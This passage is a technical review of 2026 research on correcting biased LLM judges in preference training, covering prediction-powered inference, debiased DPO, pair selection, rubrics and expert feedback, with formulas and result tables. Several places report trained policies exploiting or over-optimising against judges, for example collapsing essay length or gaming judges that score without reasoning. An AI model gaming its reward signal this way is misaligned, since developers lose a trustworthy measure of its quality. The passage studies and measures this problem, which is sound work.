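The simplest check is to read some outputs. One would probably have exposed the Llama policy, since its behaviour was so consistent. Rarer faults take more reading. If a fault appears in 5% of outputs, a random sample of 60 will include at least one example about 95% of the time.

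Blind comparisons by people take more effort but give developers a number to compare with the judge's. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small one between a policy and its starting model. Four judge models preferred the trained policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of cases. The majority of human raters preferred it in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The raters were not experts, but they confirmed that training had helped, since they were unlikely to prefer a policy that did not do what they asked.

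The Meta and Yale study had no human ratings, so both the declines and the improvements in its main results are based on gpt-oss-120b's judgements. That model makes errors even when no policy has been trained against it. On the three benchmarks in *R-Align*, it matched the reference labels for 64.5% to 90.6% of pairs. The policies were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the two Qwen policies did not reach the Llama policy's level on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. It is therefore unclear how often training against a reasoning judge leads to the same outcome, particularly for larger policies and newer judges.

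## Correcting a judge with human labels and written criteria (2026)

A developer who can't find an unbiased judge can try to correct the one available. Several papers from 2026 do this with a few human labels, written criteria, or an expert's comments. A small study of Chinese essays shows why correction may be needed.

### Machine-sounding essays

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters sound less like a machine. The model wrote essays of about 300 characters. One stock phrase, roughly "not only … but even more", was 27 times as common in 24 model outputs as in 86 student exam essays.

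Some people think models write this way because they never hear language, so Qian first tried adding information about speech. In one attempt, software read each essay aloud, and a formula compared the rhythm and pitch with readings of human essays. Selecting the best-scoring essays reduced the average distance to the human readings from 2.28 to 1.71. But in 16 blind comparisons, people picked the better-scoring essay only 8 times, and a judge model picked it 9 times.

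This few comparisons can reveal only a very strong preference, of about 85% or more by Qian's estimate. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 300 pairs. Qian argues that there was no difference to find, because the judge could easily tell human essays from the model's. But that is easier than comparing two essays by the same model.

Another score combined 18 features of the text, with weights fitted to the judge's choices on 182 pairs. On eight new prompts, the highest-scoring essay beat the lowest-scoring one in 62.5% of comparisons, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out chance. The judge's explanations mentioned coherence and factual mistakes, which none of the features measured.

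Qian then used the judge's choices directly as labels for DPO. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to pass a test on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got them all right. An earlier pilot version had correctly identified 22 of 24 single texts and all 24 pairs, while the human rater's best score was 75%. This calibration shows that the judge can recognise machine-written text, but not that it would agree with human readers about which of two machine-written essays is better.

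The policy wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts. The judge compared 382 pairs of essays twice, in separate runs with the order reversed, and gave the same verdict both times on 307. Qian used 240 of these pairs for training and held out the other 67, which came from eight prompts not used in training. The win rates below are based on the judge's comparisons of 24 pairs of new essays.

| Training | Median length in characters | Win rate against the starting model |
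|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | – |
| DPO on 89 pairs | 151 | 83.3% |
| DPO on 240 pairs | 75 | not tested |
| The same, with a strong SFT term | 173 | not tested |
| The same, with a weak SFT term | 156 | 77.1% |

After plain DPO on 240 pairs, the model wrote essays a quarter of the length the prompt asked for. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the training pairs, the opposite of the usual bias towards length. Part of this preference may have been justified, since the starting model often repeated itself. Using only pairs of nearly equal length did not solve the problem, perhaps because a conversational style also tends to be brief.

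Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss made the outputs longer again. The model lost the new style when this term had a large weight but kept it when the weight was small. (The paper gives the final model's median length as 213 characters in the text and 156 in the table.) Repetition and stock phrases almost disappeared. However, the judge preferred the final model to the one trained on 89 pairs only 47.9% of the time. The extra pairs had improved the style measures, but the judge did not prefer the resulting essays.

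No people compared the finished models, and the same judge model labelled the pairs and evaluated the results. It is therefore unclear whether the essays became more pleasant to read. It is also unclear how much of the judge's preference for short essays was a bias, which human labels on some of the pairs could have shown.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Suppose that a judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer text in 70% of them. People then label a random 200 of the same pairs. On those 200, the judge prefers the longer text in 72% of cases and people prefer it in 57%, so the judge overstates the preference by 15 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall figure gives a corrected estimate:

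70% − (72% − 57%) = 55%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes a proof that the estimate is right on average, and a formula for its variance:

p(1 − p)/N + (D − b²)/n.

Here N is the number of judge labels, p is the judge's overall rate, n is the number of human labels, D is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree, and b is the judge's bias (0.15 in the example). With 10,000 judge labels, the first term is tiny, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

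How much the judge's labels help depends on D, the share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with people. If the judge made only the errors that cause the bias, D would be 15% and the margin of error about 5.0 points. At D = 25% the margin would be 6.7 points, which is almost no improvement on the 200 human labels alone, which would give 57% with a margin of 6.9 points. At D = 30% the corrected estimate is less precise than the human labels alone.

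The PPI++ refinement avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the example the estimate becomes 57% − λ(72% − 70%), which is 55% when the judge has full weight and 57% when it has none. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the data determine λ and that, with enough labels, the result is never less precise than the human labels alone. With very few labels the method can still do worse than ordinary statistics, so the paper's software requires at least 15 labels.

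All of this assumes that the 200 pairs are representative of the rest. A random sample is representative when people label it, but training changes what the policy writes. If the policy learns to open every answer with a compliment that the judge favours, and few of the 200 pairs contain one, the judge's bias on the new answers could be much larger than 15 points. The developer would then need new human labels on the policy's latest outputs.

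### Debiased DPO

Correcting an average does not reveal which labels are wrong. But DPO minimises an average too, the average loss over all pairs, and Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct that in the same way. Their debiased DPO (DDPO) uses a large set of judge-labelled pairs and a smaller set that both the judge and people have labelled:

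loss = average of ℓ(judge's label) over the large set − average of w · [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)] over the small set,

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. If the judge and the person agree, the square bracket is zero. If they disagree, it simplifies to x, the gap in implicit reward in favour of the response the person chose. So the correction subtracts w·x for each disagreement, which pushes the policy towards the person's choice.

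In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence fades as the policy learns it, but this push stays constant because the derivative of w·x with respect to x is always w. A flexible enough policy could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by memorising the disputed pairs and widening their gaps. The proof for DDPO excludes this by assuming that rewards are bounded.

The weight w is needed when different models wrote the two sets of responses. It is the product of two ratios, one for each response. Each ratio is the response's probability under the model that wrote the large set divided by its probability under the model that wrote the small set. If the models are the same, w is 1. Otherwise it can become extreme. For example, an average ratio of 1.1 per token over two forty-token responses gives a weight of about 2,000.

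Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the policy's shortfall in reward that depends on the number of human labels, n, and the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, ν, through √(ν/n). If the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, this part of the bound is as small as it would be with four times as many human labels and no judge. However, the bound also grows as the smallest probability in the reference model shrinks, so it is very loose for long texts.

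The IPO-style counterpart, DIPO, tries to maximise the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the reference model's, minus the usual penalty for drift. The judge estimates this probability on fresh responses, and DIPO subtracts an estimate of the judge's bias. Leaving out the prompt, the bias is the average over the human-labelled pairs of

½ (ẑ − z) · [π(y₁)π_ref(y₂) − π(y₂)π_ref(y₁)] / [g(y₁)g(y₂)].

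The judge's label ẑ and the person's label z are each 1 if y₁ is preferred and 0 if y₂ is, and g is the probability of a response under the model that wrote it. The formula gives more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is likely to write, so the correction changes with the policy. But if the policy no longer writes anything like the labelled responses, π(y₁) and π(y₂) are close to zero for every pair, so the estimated bias is close to zero too, however large the real bias is.

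For the main DDPO experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped a random 40% of the labels to imitate a judge, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. The DIPO experiments used a similar mixture. The table shows win rates at low temperature, against the starting model for film reviews and against the datasets' own texts for the other two tasks. The DPO and IPO columns are not comparable because the labels and evaluators differed.

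| Task | DPO, mixed labels | DDPO | DPO, all labels true | IPO, mixed labels | DIPO | IPO, all labels true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

DDPO had true labels for only a fifth of the pairs, but it did almost as well as training on true labels for all of them. DIPO gained less, and on summaries it did slightly worse than a simpler offline version of IPO without the correction, which reached 73.1%.

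The experiments do not test ordinary DPO on only the 20% of pairs with true labels, the comparison a developer would most want. This training might have done as well. By the variance formula above, adding a judge that is wrong 40% of the time makes an estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. Giving the human labels extra weight also helped DIPO, raising its win rate on summaries to 77.6%.

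Randomly flipped labels also lack the biases of real judges. A more realistic test used a small Qwen3 model as the judge and a larger one in place of people, and the two agreed on 62.4% of pairs. DDPO won 79.1% of dialogue comparisons, compared with 72.3% for mixed labels and 83.7% when all labels came from the larger model. In all the DDPO tests, the human-labelled pairs were a random part of the same dataset, so w should have been 1 and its effect remains untested. *DeDPO* (2026) proposes a similar correction for training image generators.

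### Choosing which pairs people should label

Measuring a judge's bias takes a random sample of pairs, but a developer who wants to correct individual labels would rather have people check the pairs that the judge probably got wrong. Split votes are a simple way to find some of them. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, had four people check 50 pairs on which three judge votes were unanimous and 50 on which they split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the judge's label on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split pairs.

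Another way, described in *RLTHF* (2025), is to train a reward model on the judge's labels and use its scores to find pairs that the judge has probably mislabelled. People then label only those pairs.

Neither method will find a bias that the judge applies consistently. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, its votes will be unanimous, and a reward model can learn its rule perfectly. The developer therefore also needs human labels for some randomly chosen pairs. A single sample can focus on doubtful pairs and still be used to estimate bias if every pair has a known chance of selection. For example, if people label a random 40% of the doubtful pairs and 5% of the others, each labelled doubtful pair counts 2.5 times in the estimate and each of the other labelled pairs counts 20 times.

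Selecting pairs for the judge to label can also make its bias worse. If a judge overstates people's preference by 10 points on half the pairs and understates it by 10 on the other half, its errors cancel out. But if a selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from the first half, the judge overstates the preference by 6 points on average. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a selection rule that takes this effect into account.

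The model gives the log-odds that a person prefers one response as X·θ, where X describes the difference between the two responses and θ holds the weights people give to its features. The judge's log-odds are X·θ + W·a, where W·a is its bias. If the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every selected pair, we cannot tell from the judge's choices whether they depend on accuracy or length. When θ and a are single numbers, allowing for the bias leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the judge's information about θ, where ρ measures how far the two effects overlap. The selection rule picks pairs with little overlap and gives priority to information that would change the policy's behaviour.

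Du and colleagues tested the rule on human votes from LMArena, with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Allowing for bias reduced the average ρ² from 0.70 to 0.29. It also lowered the estimated loss from using the learned preferences by 29%, although the researchers did not train a language model on them. Accuracy in predicting human votes barely changed, from 58.21% without the allowance to 58.27% with it, and choosing pairs at random gave 58.22%.

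The method also requires an estimate of the judge's bias, which the researchers made from 8,575 other comparisons with both human and judge labels. They did not count these comparisons in the budget. In simulations with little such data, the simpler rule did better. A developer with only a few hundred human labels would probably do just as well choosing the judge's pairs at random.

### Building pairs from explicit standards

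Human labels can show that a judge is wrong on average, but a preference label doesn't record the reason for a choice. If the chosen answer cites better sources and is also longer, DPO may reinforce either feature. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from a written criterion and build pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they meet it.

For a criterion such as "cite primary sources", a language model writes prompts where the criterion might matter, and several models write 20 responses to each. DeepSeek-V3.2 then gives every response two scores from 1 to 10, one for meeting the criterion and one for general quality without seeing the criterion. Prompts remain only if the responses that meet the criterion also score moderately higher for general quality. For each possible pair the researchers then compute

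attribution ratio = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B),

where Δ_A is the difference in the criterion score and Δ_B the difference in general quality. If the criterion scores are 9 and 4 and the quality scores 8 and 6, the ratio is 1 and the pair can stay. If the criterion scores are 8 and 6 and the quality scores 9 and 4, the ratio is 0.4, below the cut-off of 0.6. Most of the difference in quality must then come from something else.

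A ratio of 1 does not prove that the criterion explains the preference. In the first example, the two-point difference in quality could be due entirely to length. The same model also produces both scores, so neither check will detect a bias it has under both prompts.

Training Qwen3 8B on 20,000 of these pairs raised its score on a creative-writing benchmark from 59.0 to 74.5, while training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset left it unchanged. But the criteria came from HelpSteer3's pairs, so the method still relied on human preferences. The legal experiment is a better test of whether the method works without them, because its criteria came from about 2,000 provisions of Chinese law. Selecting pairs with both scores raised the model's result on a legal benchmark from 41.3 to 47.9. The result was 44.1 with only the criterion score, 42.5 with only the general score,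 and 33.4 with random pairs from the same responses. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Revising a rubric during training

Written criteria can also be part of the training prompt. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a rubric (a list of things to prefer and avoid) alongside both responses in a pair. The rubric appears less often as DPO proceeds, and the finished model works without it. The policy then reviews its failures and proposes changes to the rubric for the next round, and a program rejects edits that differ too much from the original. The pairs and their labels stay the same.

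Adding the rubric had mixed effects. Compared with ordinary DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data, it raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 15.4 to 19.6 but lowered Mistral 7B's from 40.4 to 32.5.

The first revision changed one item, on factual accuracy. The old wording left it unclear what counted as "common knowledge", and the new wording required such knowledge to have an explicit source. To isolate the effect of this edit, the researchers continued training the same Qwen3 model with each rubric. The old rubric led to slightly higher scores on reasoning (18.1 against 17.8) and Arena-Hard (54.6 against 54.5). The new rubric did better on MT-Bench (6.83 against 6.42), but both scores were below the 6.93 from before the extra training. The policy had also proposed the edit after seeing feedback on some of the test questions, so there is little evidence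 that the revision helped.

A rubric directs the policy to particular features of a pair, but it can't correct a wrong label, such as one that favours an answer with an invented fact. Building pairs from a criterion also controls the basis on which the responses are compared, but a judge must still decide whether each response meets that criterion. Neither approach captures preferences that nobody has put into words. In the Meta and Yale study, written criteria did not stop policies from exploiting judges that scored without reasoning.

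### Expert feedback in words

An expert's comments contain more information than a label and do not have to follow a fixed list of criteria. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used such comments to update a weaker judge repeatedly during training. The policy trained against the judge for a while, the expert commented on its latest responses, and the researchers updated the judge before training continued. Ye and Benton used GRPO, but an updated judge could also label pairs for online DPO.

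Qwen3 8B wrote short stories in one experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research in the other. Each model also served as the weaker judge for its own task. The "expert" in both experiments was a stronger Claude model, not a person.

To measure success, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's rating by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of that gain which a cheaper method achieves:

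(rating reached − starting rating) / (rating with direct expert training − starting rating).

A story-writing policy that improved by 31 points would therefore recover about 80% of the gap.

| How the judge used expert feedback | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| In its prompt, as a rubric or examples | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
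| Through fine-tuning | about 80% with 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Changing the judge's prompt helped with stories, but revising the rubric in later rounds added little. For research plans, the changed prompt did no better than the original. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's comments worked much better. Ye and Benton also tried choosing examples for the prompt by how much the judge's scores varied, or by how far the judge disagreed with the expert, but neither was better than choosing at random.

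The comments seem to have mattered more than the scores. A judge trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both, but policies began to over-optimise within 200 steps against a judge trained only on scores. The scores-only judge also gave a number without reasoning first, so the lack of comments may not be the only reason it did worse.

One-twentieth of the samples is still roughly 7,500 detailed comments. If each took an expert 20 minutes, the total would be 2,500 hours. No people rated the stories or the plans. As in the Meta and Yale study, the evaluator had also been used to train the judge, so part of the recovered gap may reflect weaknesses the two share. Direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers had to decide by hand when to stop.
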